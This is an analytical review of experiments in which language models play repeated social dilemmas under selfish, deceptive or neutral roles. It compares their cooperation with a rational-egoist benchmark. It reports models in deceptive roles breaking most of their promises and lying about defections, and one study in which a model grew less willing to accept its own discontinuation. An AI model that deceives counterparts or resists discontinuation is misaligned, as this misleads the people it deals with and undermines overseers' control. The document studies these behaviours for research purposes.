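Phelps and Russell fitted a statistical model to the number of cooperative choices in each game and published the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of cooperating under two conditions. Multiplying the published coefficients together gives an approximate cooperation rate for a typical selfish agent with each program. (The coefficients agree with the paper's pairwise comparisons only if the baseline partner is the one that always defects, although the paper names a different baseline.)

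| Program | Best response | March model | June model | November model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0% | 32% | 23% | 34% |
| Tit-for-tat, opens with defection | 83% | 35% | 26% | 34% |
| Tit-for-tat, opens with cooperation | 83% | 57% | 46% | 43% |
| Always cooperates | 0% | 54% | 35% | 44% |

Across the three models, the selfish roles cooperated in about 40% of rounds with the tit-for-tat programs, where the best response is to cooperate in 83%. With the other two programs, they cooperated in about 37% of rounds, though the best response is never to cooperate. The overall average is near-perfect because these two large errors nearly cancel out.

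Against the tit-for-tat programs, selfish agents defect too often. An agent that cooperates in 40% of six rounds averages 2.4 cooperative choices and 3.6 defections. Only a defection in the last round is correct, so at least 2.6 of the defections are errors in the first five rounds, an over-defection rate of at least half. The rate is higher if any of the cooperation came in the last round. Phelps and Russell analyzed how many choices were cooperative, not their order, so their results don't show whether selfish agents saved their defections for the end.

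The agents defected too little against the unreactive programs. Each cooperative move gave up $2 against the constant cooperator and $3 against the constant defector. At the rates in the table, agents in the selfish roles gave up about $5 a game against each.

The roles responded to their partners to some extent. The March and June models cooperated more with the two programs that opened with cooperation. For the November model, the differences between partners were not significant at p < 0.0001, the strict threshold Phelps and Russell chose because they had so many games. The June model also cooperated more with the cooperative tit-for-tat program than with the constant cooperator (46% versus 35%). A rational egoist would also cooperate more with tit-for-tat, since only tit-for-tat can punish it for defecting.

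None of the three models clearly distinguished the program that always defects from the tit-for-tat program that opens with defection, although a fully informed egoist would treat them in opposite ways. This may be partly because the two programs look identical for as long as the agent keeps defecting, since tit-for-tat answers each defection with another. To tell them apart, the agent has to cooperate with a partner that has just defected.

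Averages by partner still hide a lot of variation. The median selfish game had two cooperative rounds, and the middle half of the games spanned a range of five rounds out of six. Many selfish agents must therefore have cooperated in almost every round or hardly any, and few games were close to the average.

The competitive roles are harder to judge because they mix personal gain with a wish to beat others. A pure rival has no reason to cooperate with a partner that always defects, since each attempt puts it $7 further behind. By the same calculation from the published coefficients, the competitive roles cooperated with that partner in about a quarter of rounds. Their overall cooperation rate of 34% is the lowest of the five groups, but a pure rival would have cooperated less.

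Phelps and Russell informally expected that selfish agents would sometimes cooperate to win the partner's cooperation and then exploit it, which is close to the best response to tit-for-tat. But the hypothesis they tested was that selfish agents would cooperate as little as possible whatever the partner did. The results contradicted this hypothesis. Phelps and Russell also predicted that selfish roles would cooperate less than competitive ones, but selfish roles cooperated more on all three models.

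### What an agent could know

The best responses above are for an agent that knows which program it is playing, but this agent was told only that its partner was a person. Some of its errors may therefore have been reasonable guesses.

A fairer benchmark is an egoist that knows the four programs and considers them equally likely, but has to work out which one it has met. It can cooperate in the first round and defect in the second. The partner's moves reveal its program by the end of the third round at the latest, and the egoist can make the best response from then on. This plan averages 26.5 points, the highest average possible without knowing the partner's program in advance. An egoist with that knowledge would average 3.25 points more.

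Constant defection scores 25 points, only 1.5 fewer than this egoist. It does badly against the tit-for-tat programs but gets the maximum score against the other two. An agent that defected in every round of this experiment would therefore have lost little on average, even though its over-defection rate would have been 100% against half of its partners.

Unlike this egoist, GPT-3.5 was not given a list of possible partners. An egoist without the list who expected a person either to reciprocate or to defect every time would have a stronger reason to cooperate. As in the earlier ten-round example with an uncertain partner, the alternative to constant defection is to play tit-for-tat until the last round and then defect. Here that plan earns 10 points more than constant defection with a reciprocator and 3 fewer with a constant defector, so it is better whenever the chance of meeting a reciprocator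 is above 3 in 13, or 23%.

### Models with no selfish role

Experiments without a selfish role show a model's baseline behavior. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, told GPT-4 that it would play ten rounds and gave it only a description of the payoffs. One partner was a program that defects in the first round and cooperates in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after the first defection. The result held when the experimenters changed the labels and order of the options, and when they described the payoffs as points, dollars or coins.

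This play, which Akata and colleagues describe as unforgiving and selfish, isn't over-defection. The program cooperates in rounds two to ten whatever GPT-4 does, so defecting against it earns the most. Each time the program cooperated despite GPT-4's defections was further evidence that it would not retaliate. When the experimenters told GPT-4 what the program would do in each round, it defected in all ten, which is the best response. When they told it instead that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it began cooperating again in the third round. This may be sensible with a fallible human partner, but it lowered GPT-4's score against this program.

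Of the three scripted partners in that experiment, one always cooperates, one always defects, and one defects once. None reacts to the agent's moves, so constant defection is the best response to all of them. The agent therefore could not have defected more than a rational egoist would.

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, also used unreactive partners, but the models they tested erred in the opposite direction, by cooperating too much. They told GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 to get as many points as possible "in the long run" and had them play 100 rounds against programs that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. A rational egoist that recognized such a program would defect in every round. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated often and were especially forgiving when the partner defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 mostly defected, except against a partner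 that always cooperated, even though defecting would have earned more there too.

Confusion about the rules probably doesn't explain why the models, even with a payoff instruction, defected less than an egoist would. Fontana and colleagues quizzed them during play about the payoffs, earlier moves and running totals, and the models answered most types of question correctly 80% to 100% of the time. They may still have failed to notice that their partner was playing at random, or they may have noticed and cooperated anyway.

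More recent models vary widely in how much they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers without giving them a role. In ten games that measure cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games, average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

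These two models faced different partners. Nine of the larger models, including Opus 4.6, played only scripted opponents, playing each game once against each opponent. The other 16, including GPT-5 Nano, also played each other and copies of themselves. Cooperation ranged from 23% (GPT-5.3) to 71.5% among the nine, and from 1.5% to 56.8% among the other 16. Both ranges are wider than the 15-point difference between Phelps and Russell's selfish and control groups.

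Cooperation rates also changed between generations of models from the same developer. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. The 2023 results for selfish roles are therefore a poor guide to how a later model would play the same roles.

Affonso wrote 13 scripted opponents for the prisoner's dilemma. A rational egoist defects in every round against at least five of them: the programs that always cooperate, always defect or choose at random, and two that do the opposite of the agent's last move. Cooperating can earn a higher score than defecting against the others, which include tit-for-tat and grim trigger. So the best play overall would have been a moderate rate of cooperation.

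How the models reacted is more informative than their averages. The percentages below pool all ten games and all opponents.

| Model | Cooperation after partner cooperated | Cooperation after partner defected | Cooperation in round 9 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
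| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 reciprocated until the end was near and then almost always defected in the last round, much as an egoist would with a tit-for-tat partner. Opus 4.6 also reciprocated but cooperated in most final rounds, when no partner could reward or punish it. Cooperating in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma gives up points against any opponent. The strongest Claude models also cooperated in every round with the program that always cooperates, though an egoist would always defect against it. Affonso suggests that these models may treat cooperation as an end in itself, or may just not be inclined to reason backward from the last round.

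GPT-5 Nano defected almost regardless of its partner, so it would over-defect against a reciprocator even without a selfish role. If a researcher gave it a selfish role and saw 1% cooperation, the role would explain almost none of the result. To measure a role's effect, researchers need to compare how the same model plays against the same partners with and without the role.

### What scripted opponents can and cannot show

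Playing an agent against a scripted opponent can show that a defection lost points, but not that the agent had reason to expect the loss. Telling the agent its partner's rule removes that doubt. Akata and colleagues did this with the partner that defects once, against which defecting was the right choice. Doing the same with tit-for-tat would directly test a selfish role, since an agent that understood the rule and still defected in the early rounds would be knowingly lowering its own score.

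The verdict also depends on which programs are included. If Phelps and Russell had left out the constant cooperator, the ideal cooperation rate would have been 56%, and constant defection would have fallen more than 6 points short of the best average score instead of 4.75. With only the two tit-for-tat programs, the ideal rate would have been 83%. A selfish agent that cooperates 41% of the time looks ideal in the original mixture and far too uncooperative in the other two. Reporting results for each program separately avoids this problem.

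A scripted opponent cannot become suspicious, change its strategy or try to exploit the agent in return, so these experiments don't show what happens when two selfish agents meet. Cooperation is also unusually easy to restore with tit-for-tat. With payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0, an agent that defects in the first of six rounds and then plays as well as possible finishes 3 points below the best possible score against tit-for-tat, and 10 points below it against grim trigger.

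## Models told to maximise their own score when cooperation can pay

When two models play each other, neither knows what rule the other follows, so each has to guess whether its partner will return cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues put six models in this situation, with only the instruction to maximize their own total points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Alibaba's small Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. In the games with a repeated partner, every combination of models, including copies of the same model, played three times.

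Two of the four games were the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game described earlier. In the third, the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players earn that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns it minus 2. Two players who name 5 earn 5 each, but if one names 4 instead, that player earns 6 and the other earns 2. In a single round, rational players name 2, because undercutting any higher number by 1 earns more than matching it. In the fourth, the trust game, one player decides whether to put more money into the other's business, and the other decides whether to share the returns. If both cooperate, each earns 10. If the second player keeps everything, it earns 20 and the investor earns nothing. If neither cooperates, each earns 4.

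When the games lasted one round, five of the six models almost always defected, as a rational egoist would. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its point in about 80% of cases. Cooperating lowered its score in the prisoner's dilemma, where it averaged 0.72 points and the other models averaged between 1.06 and 1.28.

### The same partners every round

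In the repeated version, Tewolde and colleagues told the models that there was an 80% chance of another round after each one, and showed them the moves of the last three rounds. Every game ran for 15 rounds, but the researchers weighted each round's payoff by the chance that the game would have reached it, so the scores match the game described in the prompt.

Cooperation can be an equilibrium in all four games. In the traveler's dilemma, the grim-trigger threshold is (6 − 5)/(6 − 2) = 0.25. In the trust game, only the second player is tempted to defect, and that player's threshold is (20 − 10)/(20 − 4) = 0.63. The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. In the last two columns, players have a new partner each round and have access to that partner's record.

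| Game | Threshold, same partner | Single round | Same partner | New partners, record | New partners, fuller record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public goods | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust game | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Average | | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

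In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, these scores equal the weighted cooperation rate, so with the same partners the models cooperated in 77% and 33% of their choices, respectively. The trust score is less informative because the two players' payoffs add up to 20 whenever the first player invests, whether or not the second shares. A score of 0.89 therefore means only that the first player invested in 89% of rounds.

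The thresholds do not predict the results. The models did poorly in the traveler's dilemma, where cooperation is easiest to sustain, and best in the trust game, where it is hardest. Scores were low partly because GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, before any partner had given them a reason to.

### What the early defections cost

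In the public goods game, an egoist makes a mistake by defecting in the first round only if the chance that both partners will contribute conditionally is above the 25% threshold calculated earlier. Suppose the three models that often defected at the start always did so, and the other three always contributed until someone defected. Two partners drawn at random would then both be conditional contributors exactly 25% of the time, so an egoist would earn about the same by contributing or defecting in the first round.

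In the traveler's dilemma, an egoist should be much more willing to cooperate. Naming 5 until the partner undercuts earns 25 points against a partner that does the same and 8 against one that always names 2. Always naming 2 earns 12 against the first partner and 10 against the second. Cooperating gains 13 points against the first and loses 2 against the second, so it has the higher expected score whenever the chance of a cooperative partner is above about 13%. Half the models opened cooperatively, so the actual chance was far higher.

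The models' actual earnings fit these estimates. The table shows average points per round with the same partners, first in the original equal mixture of six models and then after the selection process described below. The models in the last three rows often defected at the start.

| Model | Public goods, original mixture | Public goods, after selection | Traveler's, original mixture | Traveler's, after selection |
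|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.20 | 1.50 | 3.54 | 4.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 1.16 | 1.49 | 3.48 | 5.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.18 | 1.49 | 3.34 | 3.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 3.02 | 3.99 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.16 | 1.24 | 2.70 | 2.67 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 1.31 | 2.37 | 2.86 |

In the original mixture, the early defectors earned an average of 0.03 points a round less than the others in the public goods game and 0.76 less in the traveler's dilemma, where full cooperation is worth 3 points a round more than full defection. The larger gap is evidence of over-defection, because the early defectors earned less against the same partners. It doesn't isolate the effect of the first move, because the models also differ in how they play later. GPT-4o in particular sometimes worked out the best action and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable", so some of its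 losses come from confusion about strategy rather than selfishness.

### When better-paid models spread

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned more. They began with equal shares of the six models and used the payoffs from the experiment to update the shares 1,000 times. At each step, models that earned more than average gained share from those that earned less. Biologists and economists call this process replicator dynamics. The models themselves did not learn or change.

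In single-round games, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02, because defectors earned more and displaced the few cooperators. With repeated partners, it rose from 0.59 to 0.99 as models that could establish cooperation took over. The process favors models that earn more, which suggests that the others had been losing points by defecting early.

However, the rise doesn't show how much an early defector lost in the original mixture. A model that cooperates with its own copies benefits more as it spreads, because it meets them more often. Its advantage may therefore be much larger at the end than at the start, as it was in the public goods game.

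The final population is a useful test because nearly all the partners in it cooperate. In the public goods game, a model that contributed with them earned about 1.5 points a round, while constant defection would earn 1.2 if the partners never forgave it. Free-riding left GPT-5.2 with 1.29, Qwen3-30B with 1.24 and GPT-4o with 1.31, all closer to the constant defector's score than to the cooperator's. In the traveler's dilemma, the same three models also fell well short of the best score, and Claude fell short too, though the estimates there vary more between repetitions of the experiment.

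### The chance of another round

One might also expect a rational egoist to cooperate more when the game is more likely to continue. Tewolde and colleagues tested this in the prisoner's dilemma with continuation probabilities of 70%, 80% and 90%. With the same partner, the models cooperated in 86%, 77% and 84% of their choices, so there was no trend.

This may not be an error. All three probabilities are above the 50% threshold, and cooperation is risk dominant at each, so an egoist that was fairly confident in its partner would cooperate at all of them. An egoist that doubted its partner would respond to the continuation probability, because as it rises, the minimum chance of a cooperative partner that makes cooperating worthwhile falls from 43% to 25% to 11%. Testing whether the models take the incentive into account at all would require a probability below 50%, where an egoist should stop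 cooperating.

With new partners and a simple record, cooperation fell from 54% to 41% to 32% as the continuation probability rose, when it should have risen. Confidence that a partner will reciprocate can't explain this fall.

### The models' stated reasons

Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read the models' written reasoning and mark which of 15 possible justifications appeared in it. They left out the version of Gemini that doesn't reason. The two most common justifications were maximizing one's own payoff and looking for an equilibrium, and models gave both whether they cooperated or defected. They almost never mentioned wanting to beat the other player, so it is unlikely that they took the instruction to maximize their own payoff as an instruction to win. However, written reasoning may not reflect everything that determined a model's choice, and GPT-5.2 was also one of the models in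 the experiment.

In the public goods game, about 90% of the reasoning referred to the model's own payoff, while arguments about influencing the other players were less common. This is what one would expect if a model compares payoffs in the current round and gives too little weight to how others will respond. GPT-5.2, which often defected early, also gave the least attention to influencing others.

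### Reputation as a selfish reason to cooperate

In the donation game, a donor that bears a cost c to give a stranger a benefit b becomes the recipient in its next encounter. If the next donor helps only those with a good record, the first donor in effect gives up c now to receive b one round later. With a discount factor of δ, that future benefit is worth δb today, so the threshold is δ ≥ c/b. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 is a two-way version of the same exchange, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, so its threshold is 0.5.

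A rule called standing separates punishers from exploiters by giving a player a bad label only if it defects against partners in good standing. To apply it, players need to know whom each defector was facing and whom those partners had faced before. Tewolde and colleagues prove that this information allows cooperation in a subgame perfect equilibrium if the continuation probability is high enough. When players see only a list of each partner's past games, they prove only the weaker result of a Nash equilibrium, because players may have no reason to carry out the punishment.

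In practice, the models cooperated less with the fuller record than with the simple one, and the average score fell from 0.32 to 0.23. The nested histories may have been hard for them to use. In the first round of these games, all the models except the two versions of Gemini defected 50% to 100% of the time in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. In later rounds, they defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, so a good record benefited a player less than the theory assumes.

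Judging the models by the payoff they gave up changes the assessment of those that defected. With the fuller record, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning averaged 0.95 points in the public goods game, although a player that always keeps its point is certain to earn at least 1. Qwen3-30B earned 1.15, the most of any model. Free-riding raised a model's score with these partners, and Gemini made the clearest mistake by cooperating too much.

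### Gossip among self-interested agents

Zhu and colleagues obtained far more cooperation by letting agents talk about each other. Nine agents played a donation game in which each donation took 1 point from the donor and gave the recipient 5. Every pair met only once, so nobody could repay a donor directly, and each agent made four donation decisions. After each decision, the recipient could post a public message about the donor in a praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical tone. Posting did not lower an agent's score, and agents could lie.

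The prompt is more explicit than a simple instruction to maximise payoff. It describes the agent as "self-interested, far-sighted, rational", defines its utility as only its own expected payoff, and includes the question of whether deviating now would improve its total. This is close to a definition of the rational egoist. In most conditions, the prompt also includes instructions on how to look for an equilibrium.

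Zhu and colleagues varied the rules so that cooperation could be an equilibrium in some conditions but not others. They prove that it cannot be one if the agents know when the game will end, or if there is no gossip. With gossip and no known end, the threshold discount factor is 0.2, so cooperation can be an equilibrium at 0.5 and 0.99 but not at 0.1. At 0.1, even receiving help at every later opportunity would be worth only about 0.5 points to a donor, less than the 1 point it gives up by helping.

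Each population consisted of copies of one model. The table shows how often the agents donated. A rational egoist would never donate in the first three conditions but could donate in the last two. Zhu and colleagues class the first four models as chat models and the rest as reasoning models.

| Model | Known end, gossip | No known end, no gossip (0.99) | Gossip, discount factor 0.1 | Gossip, 0.5 | Gossip, 0.99 |
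|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 36% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 0% | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54% | 0% | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 8% | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 2% | 0% | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0% | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 0% | 52% | 65% | 73% |

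OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode behaved almost exactly like rational egoists who expect others to reciprocate. They gave little or nothing when helping could not raise their own score, and usually helped when it could. When DeepSeek explained its choices, it compared what it would save by defecting with the donations it would later lose, and it reached different conclusions at different discount factors. Both models donated every time at a discount factor of 0.99 even after the researchers removed the explanation of equilibria from the prompt, so their cooperation there did not depend on that hint.

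Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models follow incentives while chat models often cooperate too much. The table supports the first claim for two models, but Kimi K2 donated half the time at a discount factor of 0.1, where donating could only lower its score. The second claim depends heavily on GPT-4o mini, which donated nearly every time in four of the five conditions. DeepSeek-V3.1 ran in both reasoning and chat modes, which allows a closer comparison. In chat mode, it donated too much in only one of the three conditions where an egoist would donate nothing.

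Some agents also defected where cooperation could have increased their score, and their explanations sometimes contained clear errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite justified one defection by claiming that the game had no mechanism for future retaliation, although according to the prompt all future agents could read the recipient's message. Qwen3-235B made a similar mistake in a variant where donors could also report on themselves. It predicted that the recipient would report the defection truthfully, yet wrote that "no future punishment is credible due to lack of history" and chose to defect and lie about it. In that variant, Qwen3-235B agents never donated and earned nothing, while DeepSeek's reasoning mode always donated and earned a discounted total of 15.4 points per agent.

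Zhu and colleagues also added two programmed agents that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most of the models, these two still earned less on average than the ordinary agents, so constant defection was usually the worse strategy in a population with working gossip.

### Why gossip worked better than records

The two experiments use different games, but Zhu and colleagues also tested a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, which is closer to Tewolde and colleagues' game. With gossip, no known end and a discount factor of 0.99, the eight models cooperated in 65% of their choices on average. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, the cooperation rates were 41% with a simple record and 36% with the fuller one.

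We would expect a gap between the two experiments even if the agents were rational egoists, because the incentive to cooperate was much stronger in the gossip experiment. A cooperator there paid 1 to give its partner 5, compared with 2 in the other experiment, and future payoffs counted for nearly as much as present ones. Suppose that the other players either all punish defectors or all defect regardless. An egoist does better by cooperating if the chance of facing punishers is above 1 in 396 in the gossip experiment, or 1 in 4 in the other. In the gossip experiment, it would therefore defect only if it were almost certain that nobody would reciprocate.

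The partners also differed. An agent among copies of itself is more likely to meet others that interpret a record as it does, whereas Tewolde and colleagues mixed six models, some of which defected early. The form of the information may also matter. Agents that see a list of past moves have to work out how to treat someone, while a message of praise or criticism makes this clear. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or 1 without saying which meant good behavior, cooperation fell sharply. Because the two experiments differed in incentives, partners, prompts and models, comparing them can't show how much each contributed.

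The results are more consistent than the averages suggest. In one experiment, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most single-round games, and in the other, the smaller GPT-4o mini gave help away. Almost all the newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected in single-round games, with or without step-by-step reasoning, so a model doesn't need such reasoning to follow a simple incentive to defect. Recognizing a delayed incentive to cooperate seems harder.

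Prompts can also supply some of the reasoning that leads a model to cooperate. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a resource. In one two-player version, each agent earns 0.5 if both bid 0.5, which is the equilibrium of a single round, and 0.9 if both bid 0.1. Agents told to consider only the current round settled on the equilibrium. Those told to maximize their total over several rounds changed their bids slowly, and their results depended on where they started. Agents reliably reached the cooperative outcome when the prompt explained that lower bids would benefit everyone and told them to signal cooperation and punish exploitation. This shows that the model could carry out a cooperative plan, but not that a selfish goal would lead it to find one. The game also had ten announced rounds, so backward induction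 doesn't support cooperation.

### Mistakes or failures to coordinate

Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so a group that scores 0.33 when it could have scored 1 may consist entirely of rational players who failed to coordinate because each expected the others to defect.

Several results support this. In the games with reputation records, 58% of the models' reasoning mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions. Tewolde and colleagues also tested a stag hunt, a game in which the best response to a cooperator is to cooperate. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o still often failed to choose the better equilibrium in a single round. In the gossip experiment, Qwen3-235B's donation rate of 69% has a standard error of 24 percentage points over five runs, about as large as possible for a rate between 0% and 100%. Some runs must have ended near full cooperation and others near none, as expected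 if the agents were settling into one equilibrium or the other.

Tewolde and colleagues also tested a condition in which players could propose, vote on and sign contracts to pay each other points depending on their moves. A good contract makes contributing the best choice whatever the others do, so an egoist no longer has to predict what its partners will do. The same models, still maximizing their own points, contributed in 88% of their choices in the public goods game with contracts, compared with 33% when the game was repeated. So a fixed preference for defection doesn't explain why they contributed less without a contract. But the contract removed both doubt about the partners and the need to reason about future rounds.

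Coordination failure doesn't explain all of the defection. In the traveler's dilemma, the early defectors earned less than other models facing the same mixture of partners, so they were too pessimistic about their partners. In the cooperative population produced by selection, free-riders in the public goods game passed up gains that most of their partners were ready to share. An agent that overlooks a public record of its behavior has misread the rules, whatever it expects others to do. By contrast, defection was often a reasonable response to the other players in the original public goods mixture and with new partners each round.

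### Tests from late 2026

The newest models in the two main experiments date from 2025. Two papers from October 2026 give some indication of how later agents behave, but their results differ.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), five models from different providers played a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which a group must raise enough money to avoid a possible shared loss. A rational egoist would adjust its contribution to the risk. The models often contributed close to an equal share even as the risk changed and even when another choice would have earned them more. Some continued to pay after their contributions could no longer affect the outcome. By an egoist's standard, they cooperated too much. Success in self-play can therefore be misleading, because copies that all pay a fair share out of habit will reach the target without any strategic reasoning.

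The other paper, *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), covers GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. The models chose between options that affected their own resources, a counterpart's resources, and whether each would be discontinued. GPT-5.6 Sol was sometimes willing to accept its own discontinuation to benefit the counterpart. It became much less willing to give up resources or accept discontinuation in a setting with repeated evaluations, even though cooperation with copies of itself would have been especially useful there. An egoist who expected its copies to reciprocate would have become more cooperative. The fall in cooperation alone doesn't show that the model was worse off, because that depends on how its counterparts would have responded.

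## Comparing selfish, deceptive and neutral roles in the same game

An experimenter who doesn't know the partner's strategy can still test a selfish role by running the same game twice with the same kind of partner, once with a plain payoff instruction and once with the role added. If the agent earns less with the role, the role has made it worse at serving its own interest. If it also cooperates less, this counts as over-defection.

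A higher score with the selfish role is harder to interpret, because the agent with the plain instruction may cooperate too much. A selfish role can correct part of that error without making the agent a rational egoist. Both agents also need to play against the same partner. If two selfish agents earn less than two neutral ones, part of the difference comes from each agent having a less cooperative partner. Phelps and Russell's control group provided a baseline of this kind for GPT-3.5, but they compared the groups' cooperation rates, not their earnings.

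### Deutsch's instructions to people

Psychologists used this design on people long before language models existed. In *Trust and suspicion*, Deutsch (1958) gave three groups different goals for the same prisoner's dilemma. According to Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa's *Trust*, the cooperative group was to value the other person's welfare as much as their own, the individualistic group was to care only about their own, and the competitive group was to do well and also to do better than the other person. In the cooperative group, 89% of participants cooperated, compared with 12.5% in the competitive group.

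The competitive instruction makes the players rivals, so the low figure is evidence about people who want to win. The individualistic instruction is closer to rational egoism. Deutsch expected people with an individualistic goal to cooperate only if they knew how the other person would play. But knowing this gives a rational egoist a reason to cooperate only if the other person's choice depends on the egoist's own.

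Deutsch gave the instructions verbally and reported no check that participants had adopted the goals. Experimenters who assign a role to a language model have the same problem, because they can observe its moves and its text but not its goal.

### A deceptive role in the prisoner's dilemma

Tirapongprasert and colleagues compared selfish, deceptive and neutral roles on Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google. For each combination of roles, agents played 15 games with messages and 15 without. The experimenters used the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with its stated 70% chance of another round, and reversed 10% of moves at random to imitate mistakes. They told agents in the prompt that such accidents could happen, but not how often.

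The deceptive role combines the self-interested description quoted earlier with permission to mislead the opponent. The benevolent role tells the agent to care about the opponent's payoff as much as its own and not to deceive, but also to defend its score against exploitation. The paper says the neutral agent has no motive beyond maximizing its payoff, but includes no character description for it. The neutral agent's goal seems to come from the question about its "long-run interest" that all the agents receive. The table shows what each role earned per round.

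| Agent's role | With a neutral partner | With a deceptive partner | With a benevolent partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

The paper doesn't state whether these payoffs come from the games with messages, but they fit those games better. In the table, only an all-benevolent population can't be invaded by newcomers, because benevolent agents earn 1.90 with each other and a newcomer would earn 1.84 or 1.63. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues resampled their data, an all-benevolent population was stable in 70% of the samples with messages, while an all-neutral population was stable in 86% of the samples without them.

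With a neutral partner, deceptive agents earned 0.64 points a round less than neutral agents, or about 19 points over the 30 rounds. They also earned less than neutral agents when the partner was selfish or deceptive. Comparing whole pairs would exaggerate the difference, because an agent in a deceptive pair earned 0.88 points a round less than one in a neutral pair, but 0.24 of that gap comes from having a deceptive partner.

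The deceptive agents also cooperated less. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues matched the agents' moves to a library of known strategies, the deceptive role came close to constant defection, with or without messages, while the neutral role resembled variants of tit-for-tat. The deceptive agents therefore defected more than a rational egoist would, at least in the 30-round game they played.

Even the benevolent agents earned more for themselves than the deceptive ones did, with every type of partner. The benevolent agents weren't especially generous. When agents could exchange messages, the benevolent ones intended to cooperate in only 33% of rounds, and their play was closest to a harsh version of tit-for-tat.

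The deceptive role would suit a rival somewhat better. With neutral partners, the deceptive agent averaged 1.69 points a round to their 1.55, which put it about 4 points ahead over the whole game. With benevolent partners, it finished slightly behind.

Messages helped neutral agents recover from accidental defections. After a round of mutual defection, a neutral agent returned to cooperation 9% of the time without messages and 22% of the time with them. Neutral agents broke about 1% of their promises to cooperate, so a partner could reasonably treat an isolated defection as a mistake. Deceptive agents broke 84% of theirs, and random reversals caused only 25 of these 1,261 broken promises.

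Neutral agents also made mistakes that hurt their own results. In one game without messages, a neutral agent defected in round 6 to "probe the opponent's strategy". The two players' moves then stopped matching, with one returning to cooperation just as the other retaliated, and both defected from round 20 until the end. The neutral role is therefore a useful baseline but not an example of perfectly rational egoism.

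Permission to deceive goes beyond selfishness, and the games without messages help to separate the two because agents in them have no way to lie. An all-neutral population is stable only if a deceptive newcomer earns less with neutral partners than they earn with each other. This was true in at least 86% of the resampled data sets without messages, so the deceptive role probably lowered the agent's payoff even in these games.

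How serious the error was depends on whether the benchmark is the 30-round game the agents played or the much shorter one the prompt implied. Like the false alarms discussed earlier, the random reversals make cooperation less valuable, which raises the grim-trigger threshold from 0.5 to about 0.64. That is still below the stated 0.7.

Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, meaning it stops cooperating for good after any visible defection, even an accidental one. At the stated odds, an agent that also plays grim trigger earns about 8.0 points on average, and a constant defector earns 7.6. If the partner might instead be a constant defector, grim trigger is the better choice only if the agent is more than about 72% sure that the partner is cooperative. An agent that believed the prompt and expected an unforgiving partner could therefore have had a good reason to defect. The case for cooperating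 is stronger with more forgiving partners, such as the neutral agents when they could send messages.

### Exploiting a shared orchard

The deceptive role had a very different effect in the four-player orchard game, where agents choose between harvesting apples and cleaning up waste. The table shows the average payoff per round for one newcomer and each of its three hosts.

| Newcomer and hosts | Newcomer, with messages | Each host, with messages | Newcomer, no messages | Each host, no messages |
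|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive among benevolent | 7.13 | 1.38 | 3.76 | 2.14 |
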